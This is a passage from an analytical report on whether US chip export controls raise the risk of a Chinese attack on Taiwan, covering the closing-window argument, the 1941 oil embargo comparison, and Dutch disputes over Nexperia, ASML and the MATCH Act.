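The commentary shows which arguments Beijing expects to persuade Europeans and what scholars at state institutions are allowed to say in public. It does not show that Chinese leaders expect the coalition to split, because they would have reason to encourage a split even if they thought it unlikely, and an editor can easily leave out a scholar who doubts it will happen. But the coalition's divisions are real, and Chinese diplomats can hear about them directly from the Dutch. Leaders who take these divisions seriously may conclude that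 patience and diplomacy will weaken the controls at less risk than force.

### Public opinion and beliefs about AGI

Surveys reveal little about how leaders would act, and answers can depend heavily on the question. The political scientists Adam Liu and Xiaojun Li surveyed 1,824 people in China in 2020 and 2021, and 55% supported a full-scale war to unify with Taiwan. In 2024 the Carter Center and Emory University surveyed more than 2,000 people, and about 55% agreed that China should not use force over Taiwan under any circumstances. Opinion may have changed, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. Neither result is about technology. People may also be careful about what they tell a pollster, which may help explain why over 90% of Chinese respondents said they trusted the government in surveys the white paper cites.

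The plan gives little sign that China's leaders think AGI is close or that it will decide the contest. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) reports that under the plan the government will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". This single clause comes after AI agents, robots and other technologies, and the plan gives far more space to using AI in factories, schools and hospitals. The government does take AI seriously as a security matter, and warns in the white paper that AI and other new technologies could reshape international security. But the white paper does not describe a race in which the first country to reach AGI wins.

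The order to stop buying Nvidia's chip also suggests that Beijing does not expect AGI within a few years, since a government that did would probably want every good chip it could get. This evidence is limited, because a secret AGI programme would not appear in a published plan, and the plan came out nine months before American companies found weaknesses in widely used encryption. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, call it debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is imminent. They warn that rapid American progress, continued export controls and heated American rhetoric could change his mind.

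### Do Chinese sources link chips to the timing of an attack on Taiwan?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who work at research centres in Washington, also argue that fear of falling permanently behind in AI could tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan while American companies still depend on Taiwanese chips. They stress that politics would matter more than AI in Beijing's decision. They base their argument on Beijing's incentives and do not quote any Chinese leader who makes the connection.

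At least one prominent Chinese economist, and not only Western analysts, has raised the idea that chips could be a reason to take Taiwan. In a speech in May 2022, Chen Wenling of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a state-backed think tank, said that China must recover Taiwan if the West imposed sanctions as severe as those on Russia. She added that China must seize TSMC, and objected to the company's plans to move production to the United States. But Chen was speaking about sweeping sanctions, five months before the main chip controls, and she was not a government official.

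Official texts treat chips and Taiwan separately. The white paper bases China's claim to Taiwan on sovereignty and says China will not rule out force, but it does not mention chips. The five-year plan covers chips in chapter 8 and Taiwan in chapter 60. The ministries' statements on chip rules in 2026 do not mention Taiwan.

American officials say that Xi told his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the date that analysts quote most often. That date does not come from the AI race either, since the Communist Party made 2027 a target for military modernisation in October 2020, two years before the broad chip controls, although Washington had by then begun cutting Huawei off from TSMC.

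The official silence is weak evidence, because a government that planned to attack for this reason would not announce it. Even a hint could persuade TSMC to move its factories out of Taiwan faster, which would leave China with less to gain from taking the island.

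## Do chip controls make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely?

Chip controls probably make a Chinese attack on Taiwan slightly more likely, because a country that cannot buy Taiwan's best chips loses less if the factories stop. Chinese officials do not publicly link chips to the timing of an attack. The stronger claim that China might attack to slow American AI depends on several assumptions that look doubtful in late 2026.

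### The closing-window argument

A closing window is a period in which a state believes it can still act at a tolerable price, and after which it believes it cannot. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick explain how fear of one could lead China to attack Taiwan:

1. The United States leads in AI largely because its companies have more and better chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most powerful ones in Taiwan.
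2. American export controls keep most of those chips out of China.
3. An attack that destroyed, seized or cut off the plants would therefore slow American AI more than Chinese AI, and give China time to catch up.
4. TSMC is building plants in Arizona. Once they can meet enough of American demand, an attack on Taiwan would do American AI much less harm.
5. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States is about to gain a permanent lead, they have a reason to attack before the Arizona plants are ready.

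Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to gain much independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. The years until then are also politically tense. The Chinese Communist Party holds a congress in late 2027 that may be Xi's last as leader, and Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a training game in which former officials and researchers played out an AI race. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This is not evidence that chip controls make an invasion more likely, because the game's designers build their own view of AI into its rules.

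### How much China can still buy

The controls have never cut China off completely, and Washington changed them repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. In December 2025, Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, but only to approved Chinese customers and with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026, a Commerce Department rule let officials consider each application separately, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). By June, Washington had cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance.

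Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

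Chinese companies also get chips in other ways. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

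Congress is close to making the controls stricter and harder to reverse. In July Senator Jim Banks added his AI Overwatch Act to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing denounced that bill's chip measures as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December Scott agreed to include Banks's act in the final bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and a third act on tracking exported chips. Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December.

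The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Trump had not opened Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would affect China's expectations more than its current supply. Beijing could no longer hope to get these chips through a deal with Trump alone. But the ban would last only 18 months, and Chinese leaders have seen Washington reverse itself before.

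### What an attack on the plants would achieve

Even a successful attack would leave the United States with the chips it already has. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at about 15%. China would struggle to close that gap quickly. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that Chinese chips are less powerful and efficient, and are hard to make in large numbers without advanced lithography machines, which the United States also keeps from China.

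If an attack stopped all new chip supplies to the United States, and China each year added computing power equal to 10% of today's world total, China would need about six years to close a gap of 59 percentage points. This estimate leaves out chips wearing out, which would shorten the time. It also leaves out American production outside Taiwan and war damage to China's chip industry, both of which would lengthen it.

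The delay complicates the closing-window argument, which assumes that AI will soon decide the balance of power. If AGI is two years away, American companies might build it with the chips they already own. If it is fifteen years away, they will have chip plants outside Taiwan, and China will have better chips of its own. An attack would help China most if AGI were far enough off for the loss of new chips to matter but too close for the United States to replace them. Chinese leaders would need to be very confident in their forecast of when AGI will arrive to start a war for that reason.

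Seizing the plants would probably achieve even less than destroying them. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, calls the plants a "hollow prize". The fighting could damage them, and many of their engineers might leave. The United States and its allies could also stop supplying the machines, software and chemicals that the plants need. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely.

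China might try to gain control of TSMC without invading Taiwan. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes a scenario in which months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan in 2027 frighten away commercial shipping. As Taiwan runs short of food and fuel, Chinese state-backed companies offer to buy 51% of TSMC, whose market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. Beijing promises to protect the island's trade if Taipei accepts. The United States would then have to decide whether to fire first.

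Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely, and TSMC's engineers might still refuse to work for a Chinese owner or quietly sabotage the machines. But the scenario exposes a weakness in McCallion's argument. If TSMC kept selling chips to American and European customers, their governments might not dare to cut off its supplies, because doing so would also cut off their own supply of chips.

### The plants in Arizona

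TSMC's first Arizona plant opened in late 2024 and began making advanced chips in early 2025. Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from the plant that October. TSMC expected its second Arizona plant to begin volume production in 2027.

The United States depends on Taiwan more than a count of American chip plants would suggest. AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins them to their memory. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that chips made in Arizona must go back to Taiwan for this step until packaging plants in the United States are ready, so a war over Taiwan could also stop much of Arizona's useful output. Any window for China to attack while the United States still depends on Taiwan's chips is closing slowly, which gives Beijing less reason to hurry.

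The Arizona plants could also make war more likely after they open. Pham and Scholten point out that if the United States could make its own chips, it would have less reason to defend Taiwan. Washington might then abandon the island. An attack would by then do less to slow American AI, but China would still have its political reasons for wanting Taiwan.

### The silicon shield and trade expectations

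The "silicon shield" is the belief that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island by making China hesitant to attack and the United States willing to defend it, since both need the chips. Export controls weaken China's reason to hesitate, because they leave it with less to lose. McCallion thinks the shield was never strong, because Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it saw no other way to achieve unification. He adds that faith in the shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending, which would be a form of moral hazard.

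In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues more generally that whether trade prevents war depends more on expected future trade than on its present level. A state that depends on foreign supplies has good reason to keep the peace as long as it expects them to continue. If it expects its partners to cut it off, the same dependence can make war attractive, because the state will grow weaker if it waits. This is a version of the commitment problem in which the loss of trade causes the shift in power.

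A small model shows why the type of good matters as well. Let S be the value to a state of having a supply of the good rather than going without, and let q be the chance that trade continues if the state stays at peace. Peace is then worth qS. Let W be the net value of everything else war would bring, counting territory as a gain and casualties as a loss.

If conquest would capture the supply, war is worth W + S, and the state does better by attacking when

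W > −(1 − q)S

If war would cut off the supply, war is worth only W, and the state does better by attacking when

W > qS

The table uses illustrative numbers and gives the value that W must exceed for war to pay.

| Situation | q | S | Conquest captures the supply, as with oil | War cuts off the supply, as with chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade will probably continue | 0.8 | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Trade will probably end | 0.2 | 10 | −8 | 2 |
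| Trade will probably end, but the state can make substitutes | 0.2 | 4 | −3.2 | 0.8 |

Chip controls alone do not give China a reason to attack Taiwan. Expecting a chip embargo removes most of the economic reason for peace, but it never makes war economically better than peace. An expected oil embargo can have a stronger effect, making a state fight a war that would otherwise be a clear loss. To attack Taiwan, China would need some other motive, such as the wish to govern the island or to slow American AI.

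The last row shows that self-reliance has opposite effects in the two cases. A state that can make its own fuel has less need to seize an oilfield. With chips, an attack would not capture a supply anyway, so self-reliance does not remove a reason to attack, but it does give the state less to fear from losing its imports in a war.

### Chokepoints and the "silicon testudo"

Pham and Scholten argue that the silicon shield argument puts too much weight on TSMC. The supply chain for advanced chips has several chokepoints, which are stages held by one or a few firms or states, with no ready substitute. TSMC needs lithography machines from ASML, which needs German lasers and optics. TSMC also needs design software, most of it American, and Japanese chemicals. Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

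Some researchers have found that trade still discourages conflict, but that the effect depends on which goods states trade and whether those goods come from chokepoints. Large volumes of ordinary trade are a weak restraint. Russia found other buyers for much of its energy after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, whereas a country cut off from ASML has nowhere else to buy the same chipmaking machines.

Their article reports the finding without the data, the statistical method or the size of the effect, so it is hard to judge how far to rely on it. Any such study would also have few close precedents for Taiwan, because supply chains as concentrated as the one for advanced chips are recent, and major trading partners have rarely gone to war since such supply chains emerged. The reasoning about Taiwan is therefore more persuasive as a description of incentives than as a statistical prediction.

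Pham and Scholten think broad export controls waste this deterrent. A threat to cut off supplies in wartime has less force if the United States has already cut them off in peacetime and China has had to find substitutes. They recommend narrow controls with end dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They accept that someone who thinks war is most likely in the next few years might reasonably prefer to keep China's technology behind for now.

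In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. He wants the allies to restrict chipmaking machines and their components, so that China keeps needing imported chips and its leaders are less confident that they could survive a wartime cut-off. He is less concerned with stopping sales of chips themselves, except those for weapons and surveillance.

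The two arguments are easier to reconcile if we separate chips from the tools used to make them. China stays dependent if it can buy chips but not tools, whereas selling it tools while withholding chips helps it become independent. The defence bill would tighten both kinds of control, which would keep Chinese chipmakers behind but leave China with fewer imports to lose. Pottinger himself says export controls tend to delay a rival more than they stop it, so even a successful ban on tools would preserve China's dependence only for a time.

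### The oil embargo of 1941

People who fear that chip controls could cause a war often compare them with the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. Japan imported about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets. American officials applied the freeze so strictly that oil sales stopped, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies imposed their own restrictions. The head of Japan's naval staff told the emperor that the country had enough oil for about two years, or 18 months if it went to war.

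Japan's leaders could see that their navy would weaken every month. In November the United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China and Indochina, which its leaders were unwilling to do. They decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor so it could not interfere.

This story resembles the present in several ways. A coalition withheld something its rival needed for military power, and the rival's leaders thought delay would weaken them. The coalition's smaller members were also exposed to attack. The Dutch authorities in the East Indies had joined the embargo and controlled the oil there, and Japan invaded the colony in early 1942.

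But Japan could extract oil from the territory it captured. Dutch crews wrecked many of the wells and refineries, but Japanese engineers restored much of the output by 1943. China could not repair TSMC's plants without foreign machines and parts. Even Japan's conquest eased its oil shortage only briefly, because American submarines sank the tankers carrying the oil home.

A shortage of chips is also less urgent than a shortage of oil, because China faces no predictable date when its armed forces would stop working for lack of Nvidia processors. Unlike fuel, chips can be used for years after their owner loses access to new ones. China can also make weaker chips and use more of them, although this takes more electricity, whereas Japan had very little oil at home and could make only small amounts of synthetic fuel.

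The political circumstances differ too. The embargo was nearly total, and Washington would lift it only if Japan gave up territory it had fought for. In 2026 the United States still licensed some chip sales to China and asked for money in return. China also has nuclear weapons, which protect it from the kind of defeat that Japan feared.

Historians disagree about how far the embargo caused the war, since Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and might have attacked the European colonies anyway. The case does show that an embargo can pressure a rival to act before a deadline. Chip controls would be most dangerous if they created similar pressure, which would be most likely if the ban were complete, China had no way to have it lifted, and many people believed AGI was only a year or two away.

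### Political motives and the costs of war

The Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to unification with Taiwan, and it wanted the island long before TSMC existed. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also consider political motives most important, and they list reasons for Xi to wait, including a weak economy, corruption in the armed forces and the army's lack of recent combat experience.

War would probably also end China's remaining technology trade. Its chipmakers use imported machines that need spare parts and servicing, and its electronics companies buy many chips that are not advanced enough for the controls to cover. An attack meant to slow American AI could therefore also slow Chinese AI.

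China's progress towards self-reliance in chips makes it harder to tell whether the controls raise the risk of an attack. If Chinese leaders expect Huawei to catch up, they have less reason to fear permanent inferiority, and so less reason to attack before they fall further behind. But the same progress would mean that a war fought for political reasons would do China less harm. China would be least likely to attack if it expected its own chips to improve steadily but knew that it would need foreign chipmaking tools for many years, which is roughly its position today.

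### The risk of selling China more chips

Loosening chip controls might calm fears in Beijing, but it could also strengthen the forces that would attack Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that China's armed forces are working AI into autonomous weapons, operational planning and battlefield simulations. Better chips could help them find American ships and missile launchers faster. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she had met no American from either party who wanted China's military to use American AI technology against the United States.

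Licence conditions offer only partial protection, because a civilian company could train a model on its chips and then give the military a copy without moving any chips. The number of chips also matters, since selling a few thousand to a bank would hardly affect the military balance, but selling enough to train the most advanced models might make Chinese commanders more confident of winning.

Washington therefore has to weigh the risk that China attacks because it fears falling behind against the risk that it attacks because it expects to win. The second risk seems greater if Beijing's motives are mainly political, because selling it chips would improve its chances of winning without making it want Taiwan any less.

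### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If fear about AI is driving Chinese policy towards Taiwan, military pressure on the island should change with the chip rules and with progress in American AI. If the cause is political, the pressure should instead change with events in Taiwan and Taiwan's relations with Washington.

| What to watch | Fear of falling behind in AI | Political motives |
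|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens or relaxes the chip controls | Pressure on Taiwan rises or falls soon afterwards | Little effect |
| An American company announces a major advance in AI | Pressure rises | Little effect |
| Taiwan elects a president whom Beijing distrusts, or buys American weapons | Little effect | Pressure rises |
| The Arizona plants become able to replace Taiwan's | Pressure peaks beforehand, then falls | No fall, and perhaps a rise if American support weakens |

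The record so far suggests that political events drive China's military pressure on Taiwan more than chip controls do. China's large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 followed a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and came two months before the main chip controls. China held another large exercise around the island in late December 2025. Trump had relaxed the H200 rules three weeks earlier, which should have eased fear about chips, but Washington had also just cleared its $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan.

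Military exercises are an imperfect guide to the risk of an attack, because Beijing uses them to send public messages and might avoid them before a surprise attack. If Congress passes the defence bill, Beijing's response could provide another test, but it would be hard to interpret if Trump approved the $14 billion arms package at about the same time.

Stockpiles of chips and spare parts could also mislead observers, because a government would build them whether it planned to destroy TSMC's plants or only expected tighter controls. Large new reserves of food, fuel and blood would be a clearer sign of preparation for war, but they would not show the government's motive.

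## The Netherlands under pressure from Washington and Beijing

China can respond to chip controls without force by restricting trade with the smaller countries that enforce them. In October 2025 it stopped exports of chips from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a company based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and car factories on other continents soon ran short of chips. Washington wants the Dutch to tighten their limits on ASML's sales to China, and Congress may soon take that decision away from them.

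### How the Nexperia dispute began

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech took control of it in 2019. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, so companies needed a licence to supply it with American technology. The listing did not cover Nexperia, because it was a separate company.

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions to any company in which listed firms owned at least half the shares. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order let him block major decisions at Nexperia for a year. A week later the Enterprise Chamber, a part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, confirmed the suspension of Nexperia's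 chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who is Wingtech's controlling shareholder.

Karremans said he feared that Zhang was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting for Washington. But court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to escape the coming rule. The court also had other reasons to doubt Zhang, including allegations that he had made Nexperia order more wafers than it needed from another of his companies. American pressure probably affected the timing of the dispute more than it caused it.

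China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent them to Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting, packaging and testing. About 70% of its shipments came from Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Many of the chips cost only a few cents each, but carmakers have to test a substitute before using it. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada. Nexperia's Dutch managers then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the plant had not paid for them.

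### A settlement between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi settled much of the dispute when they met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year from 10 November, and China agreed to let Nexperia's exports resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called this a gesture of goodwill.

The Dutch government was not at the meeting. It had entered a dispute with Beijing while an American rule threatened Nexperia, and Washington then gave up the rule in a wider bargain that also covered tariffs and rare earths. This resembles abandonment, though the Dutch also gained from the bargain because chip shipments began to resume.

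The two presidents could not settle the court cases. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia and left Zhang suspended. Wingtech sued in Dongguan under a 2021 Chinese law that lets companies seek damages from anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them. The court froze about $300 million of assets, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026). In July, China said it had agreed with the Netherlands to create favourable conditions for the companies to resolve the matter themselves, according to Wang's *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (2026).

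On 11 November 2026 the Dutch Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan, China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). In one, Wingtech demanded all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation continued. Wingtech says the order carries fines of up to €300 million but has no legal effect in China, so the two countries' courts are now giving conflicting instructions.

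Nexperia has already split in practice. Its court-appointed officials say Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and they are adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese side has found other sources of wafers. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech lost 406 million yuan (about $60 million) in the first half of 2026 and may bring a claim under an investment treaty, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

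The American rule could also return. Its one-year suspension ran out in November 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The officials running Nexperia cite export controls in several countries as a reason not to give Wingtech back control, so the suspended rule still influences who runs a Dutch company.

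### How Dutch controls on ASML grew

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese chipmaker. The first Trump administration lobbied against the sale, and the government did not renew the licence when it expired in 2019.

American officials then turned to an older technology called immersion lithography. Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose longer wavelength prints coarser patterns, but a layer of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. Chipmakers can produce fairly advanced chips without the newest machines by exposing the same layer several times, although this takes longer and spoils more chips.

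Washington imposed the October 2022 controls without waiting for its partners. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons: Chinese companies were buying as much equipment as they could before the rules came in, and Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. But the policy could not last without the Dutch and the Japanese, and the three governments reached an unpublished agreement in January 2023. In March the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament that exporters would need licences for the most advanced immersion machines. The requirement took effect that September.

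A month later Washington extended its own rules to some older ASML machines because they contained American parts. The Hague brought those machines under Dutch licensing in September 2024, which restored its formal authority but left the restrictions in place. The Dutch may face the same choice again, on a larger scale, under the MATCH Act.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2026. According to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), it would work in three stages:

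1. The Commerce Department would identify the "chokepoint" tools that China cannot make for itself, including at least immersion lithography machines and certain etching tools.
2. Companies could no longer sell or service these tools anywhere in China. Five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, would lose access to a much wider range of equipment and technical support.
3. Allies would have 150 days to bring in similar controls. If they did not show progress, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to foreign machines that used American software, technology or components.

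ASML could not easily avoid the third stage, because it makes key light sources for its machines in San Diego.

The final law may be softer. In June Baumgartner (2026), a Republican congressman, proposed a different version for the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would give allies 240 days, extendable once by 60. It would let exporters apply for licences, though officials would normally refuse them. It would also exempt existing plants in China whose owners are based elsewhere, and it would expire after five years.

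The MATCH Act is now due to be included in the final defence bill, and Congress aims to vote before its year-end break. Allies would still have 150 days, according to press accounts. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that, according to a senior European official, the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* supports that description, noting that the Trump administration has been reluctant to update the controls and that Congress has usually left them to the executive. European governments therefore cannot be sure that a deal with the White House would settle the matter.

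### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors say Chinese companies get around the present rules by using front companies and buying from allied firms what American firms may not sell them. Ricketts complains that this "puts American companies last", so the bill has a commercial purpose as well as a military one. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred DUV machines could print millions of advanced AI chips in 2026. They want limits on servicing as well as sales, because a ban on sales alone would leave the existing machines running.

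The Dutch object mainly to the United States deciding what ASML may sell. The foreign ministry told Politico that measures reaching beyond American borders were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Members of parliament have also written to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly says that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster.

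Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, says that Europe's controls are effective and that there is "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). But Fedasiuk and Torres' objection holds even if nobody breaks the rules, because China can make advanced chips with machines that ASML sold it legally. Dassen's argument is also weaker than it sounds, because China is already paying to develop its own lithography machines. A ban would increase demand for them, but it would also leave Chinese chipmakers with fewer good machines in the meantime.

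The bill would hurt ASML without ruining it. The company expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and demand for AI chips helped it to record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. JPMorgan estimates that the controls would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%. These forecasts do not include the cost of any Chinese retaliation against other Dutch exports.

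### Lithuania and Australia

Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius in November 2021 with "Taiwanese" in its name, although most countries insist on "Taipei". Beijing demanded that Lithuania correct this, downgraded diplomatic relations and stopped clearing Lithuanian goods through customs. Lithuanian exports to China in the first ten months of 2022 were 80% lower than a year earlier, according to the European Commission, but China had previously bought only about 1% of Lithuania's exports.

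The greater danger was indirect. Chinese officials pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts, and the German-Baltic Chamber of Commerce warned the Lithuanian government that German-owned factories might close. President Gitanas Nausėda said in January 2022 that the name had been a mistake. The government kept it anyway, although later governments have tried to repair relations with Beijing.

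Australia angered Beijing in April 2020 by calling for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. China imposed duties on barley and wine and restricted coal, beef, timber and lobster. In November the Chinese embassy in Canberra gave journalists a list of 14 grievances, which included Australia's ban on Huawei equipment in 5G networks and its laws against foreign interference. The Australian treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, estimated in 2021 that exports of the targeted goods to China had fallen by A$5.4 billion in a year, while sales of the same goods elsewhere had risen by A$4.4 billion. Winemakers suffered more because they had no comparable market. Australia kept the policies on the list, and China removed nearly all the restrictions in 2023 and 2024, after a new Australian government adopted a milder tone.

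| | Lithuania, 2021 | Australia, 2020 | Netherlands, 2025 (Nexperia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What Beijing objected to** | The name of Taiwan's office | The call for an inquiry, and older policies | Dutch control over a Chinese-owned company |
| **What China restricted** | Nearly all imports from Lithuania | Imports of selected goods | Exports of finished chips |
| **Main loss** | 80% of exports to China | A$5.4 billion in sales to China, mostly offset elsewhere | Halted car production, and a divided company |
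| **Change of policy** | Name kept | Main policies kept | Order suspended after seven weeks, court measures kept |

China got a quicker result from the Netherlands than from Australia, probably because it withheld something other countries needed. Australian farmers could sell their barley to another buyer at a lower price, but a car factory cannot run without chips. China's success was partial, since Karremans suspended the order only after China had promised to release the chips, and the court still kept Zhang from running the company. But an AI coalition depends on many materials that China controls, so its members should expect China to withhold supplies more often than it boycotts exports such as wine.

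### How often Chinese coercion works

Researchers disagree about how often economic coercion works. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of cases since the First World War. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 of the successes reported in an earlier edition and accepted only five, because he thought force or other causes explained most of the rest.

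The Australian Strategic Policy Institute counted 152 cases of coercive diplomacy by China between 2010 and 2020, including threats, diplomatic snubs and trade measures. The count doesn't measure how often the coercion succeeded. Reynolds and Goodman's CSIS study of eight cases, *Deny, Deflect, Deter* (2023), found that China had a mixed record at best in winning concessions. Fuchs and Klann (2013) found that countries whose leaders met the Dalai Lama lost exports to China, but that exports recovered within about two years.

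Beijing has succeeded more clearly when its demands were easy for the other government to meet. Mongolia promised in 2016 not to invite the Dalai Lama again. China had frozen relations with Norway after the Nobel committee honoured the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2010, and in 2016 Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. A government would find chip controls harder to give up, because doing so would anger Washington.

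These studies probably understate China's influence. They can't count decisions that governments avoided because they feared Chinese retaliation. Other governments may have kept the name "Taipei", for example, after seeing what happened to Lithuania. Companies also tend to give in sooner than states do. But some apparent successes may be decisions that governments would have made anyway. China's measures against South Korea over an American missile-defence system, and against Japan over its position on Taiwan, provide more cases, but there is no agreement on how to score them.

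### The EU's anti-coercion instrument

Lithuania's experience helped persuade the EU to adopt an anti-coercion instrument, which came into force in December 2023. It applies when a non-EU country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to change the policy of the EU or a member state. The European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. Member states then decide by qualified majority whether there is coercion, so no single government can block the decision. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on investment or exclusion from public contracts.

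China's ban on Nexperia's exports seems to fit that definition, but the EU did not use the instrument. The procedure could take most of a year, and carmakers had only weeks of stock. European countermeasures might also have prolonged the shortage. The instrument may be better suited to deterring boycotts, where the target has time to wait.

The MATCH Act arguably also fits the definition, since Congress would threaten restrictions to make the Netherlands adopt a particular export policy. Washington would reply that it was only regulating its own technology. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted the EU to consider using the instrument in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. Chen reports that on 2 December, beside Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten, Macron said Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure". He did not name Washington.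 Using the instrument against the United States would still be a serious step for countries that rely on American protection from Russia.

### Does retaliation split coalitions or bind them?

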